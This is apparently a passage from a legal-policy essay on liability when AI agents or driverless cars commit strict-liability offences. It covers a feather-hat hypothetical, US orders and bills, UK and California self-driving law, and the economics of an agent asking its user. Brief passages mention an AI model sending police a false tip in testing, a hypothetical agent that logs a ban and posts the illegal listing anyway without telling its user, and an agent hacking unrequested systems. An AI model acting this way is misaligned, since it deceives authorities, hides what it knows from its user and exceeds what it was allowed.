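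None of this changes the elements of an existing offence, as the law firm Husch Blackwell points out in *Trump Administration Clarifies Criminal Enforcement Priorities*. The order also covers only regulations, so a prosecutor could argue that the niece had broken the bird Act itself. Even if the order did cover her, it creates no rights that a defendant can enforce, so she could not get the charge dismissed on the ground that the prosecutor had ignored the order.

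The case of Michelino Sunseri, a mountain runner, shows how much this matters. In 2024 he ran up and down Grand Teton, in Wyoming, in record time, briefly using a prohibited trail. According to The New York Sun's *Trump Pardons Grand Teton Runner Criminally Convicted After Stepping Off Trail*, the Department of the Interior dropped out of the case soon after Trump signed the order, but the Justice Department carried on and won a conviction. On the eve of sentencing it offered to dismiss the case in return for 60 hours of community service and a course on looking after the wilderness. Trump pardoned him in November 2025, but few people charged with a minor offence, such as selling an old hat, could expect a president to hear about their case.

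### What agencies have done since

Lists that agencies published in spring 2026 give some idea of how many strict liability offences are at stake. HHS (2026), the federal health department, found 26 criminal regulatory offences, of which seven were strict liability offences, all from the Food and Drug Administration. For three others, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the department could not find a mental state in the regulation, so a reader would have to infer one from a statute or from general principles. The department promised to look for alternatives to strict liability "where appropriate".

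The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which is responsible for the rule on labelling toy marbles, has changed how it chooses cases to refer to the Justice Department. Its staff previously did not have to ask whether a company had acted knowingly, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Signals New Approach to Criminal Regulatory Enforcement* (2026). They must now consider whether the offence is one of strict liability and whether the company knew of the regulation. The firm warns its clients against relaxing, partly because the Justice Department can still bring a case without a referral. Staff must also consider whether a company has specialised knowledge, so the expertise of a large compliance department may count against a company.

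It is hard to tell whether prosecutions of people who did not know a rule have become rarer. TRAC's *Government Regulatory Prosecutions for March 2026* (2026) counted 187 defendants in new regulatory cases before federal magistrates that month. Speeding was the lead charge in 37.4% of them, and nearly all drivers know that speed limits exist.

In April 2025, the Interior Department's top lawyer concluded that the government cannot use the bird Act to prosecute companies that kill protected birds inadvertently (Rodriguez, 2025, *Trump Admin Moves To Weaken Migratory Bird Protections*). This narrower reading helps the owner of an oil tank but not the niece, because her agent offered the hat for sale on purpose.

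### When the agent knew and the user did not

Trump's order directs agencies to consider the harm an offence caused, what the defendant stood to gain, the defendant's expertise, and any evidence that the defendant knew of the regulation or knew that the conduct was unlawful. If the niece had written the listing herself, all of these would favour her. Suppose instead that her agent found the ban, noted it in a log she never opened, and posted the listing anyway. The order refers to what the "putative defendant" knew, and she still didn't know about the ban, so an official who read it literally would leave her alone, which seems fair.

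A less sympathetic official could point to the words "can be presumed to know". Officials have usually presumed knowledge from a person's trade or licence, but they might start presuming it from ownership of a tool that can search the regulations in seconds. If everyone with an AI agent were taken to know whatever it could have found, the order would soon protect almost nobody. It would be better to presume knowledge only of what the agent showed its user.

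The same factors weigh much more heavily against the developer. It can read the logs, and if it trained the agent on marketplace rules, it has expertise that counts under the order as a reason to prosecute. But the factors only help officials decide whether to pursue someone who has apparently committed an offence, and the developer probably hasn't. The order would therefore lead officials to spare the niece without giving them anyone else to pursue. If Congress did make developers liable, the expertise factor could also have a perverse effect, because a developer that had taught its agent wildlife law would look more culpable than one that had taught it nothing. Agencies could avoid this by stating in their guidance that legal checks count in a developer's favour.

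### Bills to count offences and require knowledge

A president can revoke the order at any time, so some members of Congress want legislation. The Count the Crimes to Cut Act would make the Justice Department list every federal statutory crime, with the mental state it requires, its penalties and the number of cases prosecuted in each of the previous 15 years. The department and 35 agencies would also have to report on the offences they enforce. The House passed the bill in December 2025 and the Senate Judiciary Committee reported it to the full Senate in April 2026, according to *H.R. 2159, Count the Crimes to Cut Act* (2026), a cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The estimate puts the cost of the Justice Department's share of the work at $7 million. The bill's sponsor, Representative Chip Roy, complained in a statement from his office that people can be criminally liable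 for "something they don't even know about". The bill would not repeal any offences itself, but the prosecution figures would probably be its most useful part, because an offence that nobody has charged in 15 years is an obvious candidate for repeal.

Representative Andy Biggs's *Mens Rea Reform Act of 2025* would go further. If a federal offence did not specify a mental state for an element, the government would have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly with respect to that element, unless the text made clear that Congress meant to require no mental state. The rule would cover offences in statutes and regulations that carried possible imprisonment or a maximum fine of at least $2,500. The House Judiciary Committee approved a version by 15 votes to 13 in June 2025, according to Open States' *Mens Rea Reform Act of 2025*. Legis1, a legislative news service, still thought its passage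 uncertain in August 2026.

The feather misdemeanour carries up to six months in prison and does not mention a mental state, so the bill would appear to cover it. The government would then have to prove that the niece knew she was offering egret plumes for sale. It must already prove roughly the same thing for the felony, so the lesser offence would lose most of its purpose. Prosecutors would argue that Congress meant the two offences to differ, because it put "knowingly" in the felony and left it out of the misdemeanour. A court might accept this, though the bill's sponsors wrote the clause about silence to defeat such arguments.

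Roy's complaint is about people who do not know the law, but the bill would not help most of them. The bill defines "knowingly" as awareness of the facts, so if the niece recognised the plumes but had never heard of the ban, she would usually still be guilty. Her ignorance of the ban would help her only if the offence required her to act "willfully", which the bill defines as knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The bill would not add that word to offences that lack it. Trump's order treats ignorance of the law only as a reason for leniency.

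A knowledge requirement would also give businesses a new reason to automate. If the house-clearance firm used an agent instead of a clerk who recognised the plumes, the firm would probably escape conviction unless a court treated the agent's knowledge as the firm's.

### Polluters and sellers of unsafe food

Critics of default mens rea bills have long objected that the bills would mainly benefit companies. The Justice Department under Obama opposed a similar proposal, partly because it would have weakened existing public-welfare laws. In a large company, the person who knows that a valve leaks may not know that it leads to a river, and prosecutors may be unable to show that anyone knew both facts.

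Food safety provides the best example. In 2011, listeria in cantaloupes grown by Eric and Ryan Jensen, two brothers in Colorado, killed 33 people. The brothers pleaded guilty to misdemeanour charges of shipping adulterated food, which required no proof that they knew about the contamination, and a judge sentenced them to probation and home detention. Under the Biggs bill, the government would probably have had to prove that the brothers knew the melons were contaminated, and farmers who never test their fruit seldom know whether it is.

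Supporters can answer that regulators could still seize contaminated food and obtain an order closing a plant without convicting anyone, and that these powers protect the next customer better than a prosecution two years later. This is a good reply for the most urgent dangers, but the threat of conviction also gives a farmer a reason to test fruit before anyone falls ill.

The objection is weaker for pollution. Many environmental statutes already require negligence, knowledge or wilfulness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws*, and the Biggs bill would leave a negligence requirement in place. Polluters also already have little to fear from enforcement. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, found that only 12% of American facilities with air pollution violations had faced any enforcement action, civil or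 criminal, over the previous year. A lack of political will and of inspectors probably protects polluters more than any rule about mental states would.

Congress could make negligence the default, a middle option between strict liability and proof of knowledge. That standard would cover a farmer who never tested his melons but probably not a niece who had no reason to question whether a hat was legal. The Model Penal Code instead allows strict liability mainly for minor violations that carry a fine and no prison term. Under that rule the niece might still have to pay a fine, but she would not be convicted of a crime.

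### Relying on existing law

Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", argued in autumn 2026 that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. Judges can adapt those laws after seeing how an accident happened, whereas Congress would have to guess. New rules also bring compliance costs. Trump complains in his order on overcriminalisation that complicated regulation favours large corporations with expensive lawyers. A complicated AI liability statute could do the same, leaving fewer developers in the market without making their agents safer.

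The administration has used safety commitments and warnings as well as lawsuits. At the end of September 2026, AI executives signed a White House statement of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call. The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, issued a sharper warning on 9 October, just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force told companies that they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that it would not tolerate delay.

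A developer reading the October warning could not tell which incidents to report or what consequences it faced for not reporting them. This is hard to reconcile with the order of May 2025, which directs agencies to state what conduct is criminal and what mental state is required.

Several experts are less confident than Bessent and Sacks that current law covers AI agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for preventing their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who favours no-fault liability, warned that nobody might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

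Weil's warning applies better to hacking than to the hat. Existing law easily covers the niece, but it may not cover the developer at all. Bessent wants creators to be liable for what they build, which would require a new rule for regulatory breaches of this kind.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the laws on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud, along with other applicable criminal laws. The targets are people who use AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or who use it during such a break-in to further another crime. The section expressly includes anyone "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that is later used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

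The order creates no new offence, and it does not cover agents that break the law without breaking into a system, such as one that lists egret feathers through its user's own account. Prosecutors must still prove intent under the hacking law, so the order is aimed at criminals who use agents as tools and offers little help when an agent hacks a system that nobody told it to access.

The two views are hard to combine. If officials stopped prosecuting people who had no reason to know a rule, and Congress added no new liability for developers, nobody would be held responsible for the hat. Civil claims would not change that, since no one has suffered a loss. A supporter could accept that result for one hat, but less easily if the same agent lists thousands.

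### Keeping the rule but softening the trap

A legislature could keep the feather ban but make it less of a trap by warning people before punishing a first breach. Since 2018, French law has recognised a "right to make a mistake". Someone who breaks an administrative rule for the first time, in good faith, can generally avoid a financial penalty by correcting the mistake, either unprompted or when an official asks. The law excludes rules that directly protect public health, safety or the environment, so it would probably not cover a feather ban. A similar American rule would help the niece only if it covered wildlife law. She could then take the listing down and owe nothing.

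When an AI agent breaks the law, it is hard to decide whose first breach it is. If an agent made the same mistake for 5,000 users, each user could receive a friendly warning letter, and the developer could leave the agent unchanged. Officials should therefore send the first warning to the developer as well and count later breaches against the developer, even if they continue to forgive each user.

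Regulators can also offer leniency to those who report themselves, as the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency has done under its current audit policy since 2000. A company that finds a violation through its own audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the part of the civil penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation, though it may still have to give up any profit from the violation. The agency also generally does not recommend criminal charges against it. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify. The policy gives companies a reason to look for problems, which the Super Intelligence Force's demand for disclosure does not.

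A developer could use such a policy after an audit of its agent's listings, but its report would also give the authorities the names of thousands of users who had committed misdemeanours. Unless the safe harbour covered those users too, the developer would have good reason not to report. The law would have to specify when the 21 days began. If an agent noted a violation in a log that nobody read for six months, the developer would say it had only just found out. It would be reasonable to start the period when a competent audit would have caught the entry.

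Official advice could help before the sale. Importers can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection how it will classify their goods, and the ruling binds customs officers. The agency publishes its rulings in a database that an agent could search in seconds. A binding ruling settles the question in advance, whereas an ordinary defence of reliance on official advice arises only after someone has been charged. But importers cannot safely rely on a ruling about someone else's goods. For agents, wildlife officials would do better to issue rulings on whole categories, such as hats with egret plumes, on which any seller could rely. If officials ruled on individual items instead, a few popular agents could send them more questions in a day than they could answer in a year.

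The last remedy is to publish rules in a form that software can use. The U.S. government already publishes the Federal Register, its daily journal of new rules, in XML, a format that labels the parts of a document for computers. But according to a notice on the journal's site (Federal Register, 2025), the XML version does not provide legal notice to the public or the courts, so an agent may work from a text that its user cannot safely rely on. Giving the XML version official status would be a cheap improvement.

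Connecting each rule to its penalty would be more useful still. The health department found that readers often have to compare regulations with statutes to learn what enforcement they face. Trump's order may incidentally help with this. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) describes a model spreadsheet that the department sent to other agencies so that they would all report offences, penalties and mental states in the same way. If every agency published its spreadsheet, an AI agent could search them together and quickly find that failing to label a marble can be a crime.

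In 2020 New South Wales went beyond labelling text and published its community gaming rules as computer code as well as prose, so that a charity planning a raffle could answer questions online and learn which rules applied. That works because the charity knows what the prize is worth. Someone selling her late aunt's hat may not know what kind of bird the plumes came from, and similar code could not show her which rules applied unless her AI agent had first identified them.

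## Driverless cars and traffic offences

Driverless cars have already forced legislatures to decide who is liable when software commits a strict liability offence. In Britain and most American states, a motorist who speeds or runs a red light is guilty even if she never saw the sign or the light. The rules also vary from place to place, so drivers may usually turn right at a red light in California, but not in New York City unless a sign allows it. Someone who lets a car drive itself through an unfamiliar city is in much the same position as the niece, because the software may break a rule she has never heard of.

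### Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The most complete answer so far is the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody watching the road. A car travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A law-following agent might use a similar limit on risk, but for cars the minister decides how much risk is acceptable. The minister also judges each car for particular places and conditions, so a car might pass for motorways in daylight but fail for city streets at night.

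Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. The entity must be reputable, competent and financially sound, and its name appears in a public register. The Act therefore settles in advance who is responsible, which is the question that makes the feather case difficult.

A person who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car misses a temporary 50 mph sign and carries on at 70, she is not guilty of speeding. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) justify this immunity partly on the ground that many strict liability offences concern how a vehicle behaves on the road.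 It would be unfair to convict her of them when the government has told her she need not monitor the car.

She keeps the duties unrelated to steering, braking or signalling. She must make sure that the car is insured and roadworthy, that its load is secure and that any children are wearing seatbelts. She must stay awake and fit to drive, and may not use a mobile phone. She also remains liable for unpaid tolls, and for illegal parking if she chooses to leave the car where it stopped. The immunity does not cover her if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it is not authorised to.

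This division would suit AI agents quite well. The niece would be responsible for facts only she could know, such as where her aunt bought a carved tusk, and the developer would be responsible for whether its agent recognised egret plumes and checked the law.

The Act also protects people who make honest mistakes more than the bird Act does. If the government suspends a car's authorisation and the user could not reasonably be expected to know, she keeps her immunity. Using a car with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is a separate offence, but a defendant has a defence if she proves that she did not know the relevant facts and could not reasonably have been expected to. A passenger who gets into an unlicensed robotaxi that looks like a licensed one would probably have this defence.

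However, a user-in-charge who relies on the immunity in court must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time. The evidence will usually be in the car's data, which the company is likely to hold. The niece would have the same difficulty if she had to prove what her agent had searched for.

### Sanctions on the company

When a car speeds, the company answers to a regulator instead of a criminal court. The Secretary of State can order the company to take steps to prevent similar infractions, or to compensate other road users for loss, inconvenience or annoyance. The minister can also impose a financial penalty, up to a maximum that regulations will set, perhaps as a share of turnover. After a single infraction, the minister can suspend or withdraw the company's authorisation, but does not have to.

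None of these powers requires proof that the company was careless. They come close to a no-fault civil penalty for regulatory breaches, which none of the American AI liability bills contains. The main difference from a fixed penalty is that officials decide whether to act and how much to demand. A careful company has no guaranteed defence, but officials may treat it leniently.

The Act also makes the software's knowledge irrelevant. A car commits an infraction if a person in control of it would have committed an offence by doing the same thing, assuming nobody can prove anything about that person's mental state. Infractions therefore include speeding but not offences that require proof of intention. In the case of the hat, the same test would cover the misdemeanour of offering egret feathers for sale but not the felony, which requires knowledge.

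Parliament kept criminal penalties for companies that give the regulator false information about safety or fail to provide information it requires. The prosecution does not have to prove that the company knew the information was false, but the company has a due diligence defence. An individual can go to prison for up to five years, or up to 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. These penalties are severe because the regulator depends on what companies tell it. A regulator of AI agents would likewise depend on developers' test results.

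Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. The rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). But the minister cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The consultation on ten draft principles closed in September 2026, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). No court has therefore had to apply the immunity, and nobody knows how willing officials will be to penalise a company for an isolated infraction.

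### The transition demand

Some self-driving cars can handle only part of a journey, such as the motorway. Before leaving the motorway, the car must alert the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. The Act calls this alert a transition demand. It is a statutory form of escalation, with rules on how the warning works and who is responsible at each stage.

The Act sets no fixed number of seconds, but the period must be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it. The warning must be perceptible to anyone who could legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends. It must then give another alert and, if the user still has not responded, deal with the situation safely, for example by slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on.

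International rules are more specific. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, the warning must intensify within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a controlled stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning. At 70 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in ten seconds.

Under the British Act, the user's immunity ends when the transition period ends, whether or not she has taken the wheel. If she has fallen asleep and an offence then occurs, she is responsible for having failed to take over. There is an exception if the offence happens because the car does not respond to her failure to take over as its authorisation requires. Once she produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If she takes control and an offence results from something the car did earlier, she is still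 protected unless she drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances.

Experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most people to take the wheel but may be too short for some. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator that drove itself at 70 mph and occasionally prompted them to take over, with no emergency or deadline. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds when free to watch the road and 6.1 seconds when reading a magazine, but times ranged from 2 to nearly 26 seconds. Some drivers may have been slow because they had no need to hurry. Still, the Act protects anyone who may legally sit in the seat, so a regulator choosing a time limit should give more weight to the slowest drivers than to the median.

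Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues switched off a simulator's automation either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. In both conditions, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. If regulators adopted a ten-second period, a driver could become criminally responsible for the car around half a minute before she was fully in control of it. Regulators could avoid this by interpreting "assume control" to mean driving competently, but a car cannot always predict a problem 40 seconds ahead.

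An agent selling a hat has much more time than a driverless car. It can wait a week for the niece to reply before posting the listing, so a rule for agents could require an actual answer from her before responsibility passes to her. Silence should not count as consent when waiting does little harm, though she might answer without reading the question carefully.

### Questions from cars with no driver

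A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat to receive a transition demand. If it meets a situation it cannot handle, a remote assistant can give it information or a new instruction. This works only if enough assistants are available. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

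Waymo said that its cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing a junction with no working lights, and that the power cut had caused a surge in requests and a backlog. Each request was a sensible precaution, but together they left cars blocking streets. A developer that sent every doubtful listing to a human reviewer could face a similar backlog if a popular marketplace changed its rules overnight, although delayed hat sales would do far less harm than blocked streets.

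A German rule comes even closer to what an AI agent would need. Since 2021, Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved operating areas, overseen remotely by a person called the technical supervisor. Sometimes a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, for instance by crossing a solid white line to get past a delivery van blocking the lane. It must then put itself in a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve it. The car must also reject any manoeuvre the supervisor orders that would endanger people.

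The supervisor receives a specific proposal and the facts behind it, which is much more useful than a general question about legality. But the procedure starts only if the software recognises that the manoeuvre would be illegal. It would not have helped with the hat if the agent had not considered wildlife law.

For cars that still have a driver, German law is less definite than British law about when the driver must take over. Under amendments from 2017, a person who switches on the automated system remains the driver in law. She may turn her attention away from the road, but must take over without undue delay when the system prompts her or when it is obvious from the circumstances that she should. German traffic offences generally require at least negligence, so she could argue that she had been entitled to look away. A court would then have to decide how obvious the problem was, whereas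 under the British rule she can wait for the alert.

### California's notices to manufacturers

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, allows police officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. An earlier version of the bill would have made manufacturers liable for any vehicle code violation by their cars. The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, opposed that version in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024), and the final law is much milder.

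The notice lists the alleged violation, the car's number plate, and the time and place. The manufacturer must send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reports a clear danger of injury. Under the statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute the notice. The Assembly's paper dates the system from January 2026, but the law could not take effect until the DMV issued regulations, which it did in April. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* gives the start date as 1 July.

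Despite that headline, a notice is not much like a ticket, because it carries no fixed penalty. The Assembly's paper also notes that police need not send the DMV a copy, and that it is unclear how they could check whether the manufacturer had sent one. A company with many violations would therefore have to report evidence against itself. It would be useful to add criminal penalties for withholding safety information, as Britain has.

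The notices matter mainly because they may lead the DMV to act on a company's permit. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the department would investigate after a notice and could restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the manufacturer could not fix the problem. Until April 2026, suspension and revocation were its only formal powers, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the company's fleet. It can now limit the number of cars, where they drive, their speed and the weather they drive in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

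### Waymo and the construction zones

The department used these powers against Waymo in November 2026, after a series of incidents that began in Arizona. Waymo's cars drove past signs and into closed freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a federal document reported by The Washington Times (2026).

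A human driver who did this could expect a ticket. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and, in June, began recalling 3,871 automated driving systems, according to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second fault could occur even if the software recognised the zone, so a better database of road closures would not necessarily fix it.

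Waymo later resumed freeway rides, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

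Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards to get the restriction lifted. The company said the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated".

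The regulators had good reason to treat these incidents as one problem. Ticketing one human driver does not change how others drive, but all the cars running the same software may make the same mistake. Seven traffic fines would also have been trivial for a company of Waymo's size, whereas losing access to freeways gives it a strong reason to fix the problem.

The incidents also show the limits of this approach. The recall and the corrective measures after May did not prevent the November incursions. The ban did stop them, but it also stopped every lawful driverless trip on California's freeways. Potter notes that Waymo claims its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. If its cars are also safer on freeways, moving passengers into human-driven cars could cause more injuries than the ban prevents. A regulator that stopped an agent from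 listing any animal product would face a milder version of the same trade-off.

### How far the comparison holds

Driverless cars are a good comparison for AI agents on the question of responsibility. In both cases, someone hands a task to software that she cannot realistically check, the software may commit an offence that requires no guilty mind, and the company behind it can correct the mistake for everyone at once. For driverless cars, Parliament protects the user, makes a named company responsible in advance and leaves the regulator to deal with patterns of infractions.

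But a car's developer deals mainly with one body of law. Traffic rules are extensive and vary locally, but they concern a limited set of actions. An authorisation can also confine the car to roads where it has shown that it can follow them. Britain is preparing to require authorities to publish speed limits, closures and parking restrictions as digital data. The niece's agent, by contrast, might need to know the law on feathers, firearms, medicines and customs declarations in one afternoon, and no minister could certify that the agent had an acceptably low risk of breaking any law.

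The agent also needs no authorisation before it starts work. California requires developers of ordinary-sized driverless cars to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before they can apply to operate commercially. No rule requires developers to test how an agent handles items such as feathered hats before offering it to millions of people. No register shows who is responsible for the agent, and it has no permit that the Fish and Wildlife Service could suspend.

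This makes it risky to copy only the user's immunity. Parliament can excuse the person in the driving seat because the government will have examined the car first. If Congress excused anyone who left a sale to an AI agent, a feather dealer could avoid liability by choosing the least careful agent on the market.

A legislature could instead authorise agents for particular kinds of transaction, as Britain will authorise cars for particular roads. A developer might apply for approval for its agent to sell second-hand clothing, show how often the agent missed protected feathers and fur, and accept responsibility for the remaining mistakes. If the niece used an approved agent, she would have immunity for the hat, but not for her aunt's shotgun unless the approval also covered firearms. The agent would have to tell her if it did not cover firearms before listing the gun.

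## Does liability reward an agent that stops to ask?

Britain will require a self-driving car to warn the person in the driving seat before it hands over control, but no law requires an AI agent to ask the niece before it lists her hat. Supporters of liability hope that large enough penalties would lead developers to build agents that ask. That depends on how the burden of asking compares with the penalties it avoids, and on who would otherwise pay them.

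### How liability rules affect behaviour

The standard economic comparison comes from Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), which assumes that society wants to minimise the cost of precautions plus the harm that remains. Suppose each sale a trader makes causes $10 of expected harm if he takes no care. Spending $3 on checks would cut the harm to $4, and spending $8 would cut it to $2. The total is lowest, at $7, when he spends $3.

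Under a no-fault rule he pays for both the checks and the harm, so he spends $3 on checks. Under a negligence rule he also spends $3 if the court sets the standard of care at $3, because he then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. He takes the same care under both rules, but only the no-fault rule discourages him from making too many sales, as the example of second-hand medicines showed.

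Unlike a no-fault rule, a negligence rule also requires a court to find out what precautions the trader took and which were worth taking. Courts cannot see some precautions, such as how often a driver checks her mirror, which is Shavell's example. A negligence standard has to leave that out, whereas a no-fault rule still gives her a reason to check. An agent's closest equivalent is how carefully it examines each photograph. A question to the user is much easier to prove because it is logged. A rule that depends on reasonable care may therefore encourage developers to add questions when better image recognition would prevent more offences.

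### When a question is worth its cost

The same reasoning works for fines. Let p be the chance that a transaction is illegal, q the chance that officials detect an illegal one, and S the sanction. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected sanction is p × q × S. If it asks a human, who would stop an illegal transaction with probability r, the expected sanction falls to p × q × S × (1 − r). The difference between the two is what the question saves. If asking costs c, then under strict liability it pays when:

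p × q × S × r > c

In a hypothetical case, officials detect 2% of illegal listings, the sanction is $15,000 (the maximum fine for the feather misdemeanour), a human stops half of the illegal listings the agent asks her about, and each question costs $1 of her time. If one listing in a thousand is illegal, each question saves an expected 15 cents in fines, which is less than it costs. The saving rises to $7.50 if one in twenty is illegal, and asking breaks even at one in 150.

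Suppose the aunt's house contains 400 items, and 20 of them belong to doubtful categories such as feathers, ivory and old medicines. Asking about those 20 costs $20 and saves $150 in expected fines. Asking about the other 380 costs $380 and saves $57. Strict liability therefore rewards an agent for asking about doubtful categories, but not about every unfamiliar transaction.

Someone has to decide which categories to flag, and liability encourages that work only where sales are common. With these numbers, asking about a plumed hat yields a net gain of $6.50. If an agent handled 10,000 of these hats a year, flagging them would be worth $65,000, which would pay for a good deal of legal research. Flagging a category with an equally obscure rule but only 50 sales a year would be worth $325, which would pay for perhaps an hour of a lawyer's time. The most obscure rules often affect few sales,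 so the categories they cover are the least likely to be flagged.

A 2% chance of detection is also a high estimate. TRAC's figures showed eight convictions under the central section of the bird Act for part of a year. Suppose prosecutors convicted ten sellers a year out of 100,000 illegal listings. Asking about the plumed hat would then be worth less than four cents, or only 75 cents if the agent were certain the listing was illegal. The fine would have to exceed $400,000 to make asking worthwhile for the typical plumed hat, and no legislature would impose that for an old hat. More inspections, or a regulator that audited an agent's listings in bulk, would do more to encourage asking than a higher maximum penalty.

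### What a defence adds

Now suppose the law provides a due diligence defence. If the agent asked and the breach happened anyway, the defence succeeds with probability d. If the agent did not ask, it fails. Asking is then worth:

p × q × S × (r + (1 − r) × d)

Under strict liability, asking saves money only if the human stops the listing. With a defence, asking may also save money when she allows it. If d is 0.8, asking about the plumed hat is worth $13.50 instead of $7.50. Shavell describes the incentive under a negligence rule as "sharp", because liability falls to zero once the defendant reaches the required standard.

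The table uses the same invented detection rate and fine, and shows how the value of a question changes with the person answering it.

| Chance the listing is illegal | How often the human stops an illegal listing | Value of asking under strict liability | Value of asking with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Half the time | $0.15 | $0.27 |
| 5% | Half the time | $7.50 | $13.50 |
| 5% | One time in ten | $1.50 | $12.30 |
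| 5% | Never | $0 | $12.00 |

The last row is a problem for supporters of the defence. If the niece approves everything without reading it, asking her prevents no offences, but the defence still makes asking worth $12 to whoever would have paid the fine. Strict liability without the defence does not reward useless questions. A court could reduce the problem by accepting the defence only where the question was likely to help, for example because it named the bird and the ban. The court would then need evidence about how users respond to such questions, which the developer probably has.

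A defence can also make asking less valuable than it is under strict liability. Suppose a court would accept an automatic search of the regulations as due diligence, so that the defence succeeds 80% of the time whether or not the agent asks. The expected fine for the plumed hat is then $3 without a question and $1.50 with one, so asking saves $1.50, a fifth of what it saves under strict liability. A defence encourages the precautions courts insist on, so unless courts treat asking as part of reasonable care, it won't produce agents that ask.

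Developers may not know in advance what courts will require. Shavell explains that when courts misjudge how careful someone was, people tend to take more care than is worthwhile, because a little extra may save them from being wrongly found negligent. A developer in this position might make its agent ask about cotton shirts. The niece would lose time, and might pay less attention when the agent asked about the hat.

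### When the firm cannot pay

Weil's warning about damages larger than a firm's assets also applies to fines. Suppose a start-up with assets of $10 million runs a selling agent on a large developer's model. The agent makes 100,000 doubtful listings a year, of which 5,000 are illegal. A regulator has a 2% chance of discovering the pattern and fining the start-up $15,000 for each illegal listing, or $75 million. Having the agent ask about every doubtful listing would cost $100,000 and halve the fine to $37.5 million. Either fine would bankrupt the start-up, so under strict liability it would save nothing by having the agent ask.

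If a defence succeeded 80% of the time, asking would cut the start-up's chance of bankruptcy from 2% to 0.4%. That reduction is worth $160,000 to the start-up, so it would ask. Shavell reaches the same result for negligence: a firm whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm it might cause may still take proper care, because doing so removes its liability. But if the start-up had only $5 million, the same reduction in risk would be worth $80,000, less than the questions cost.

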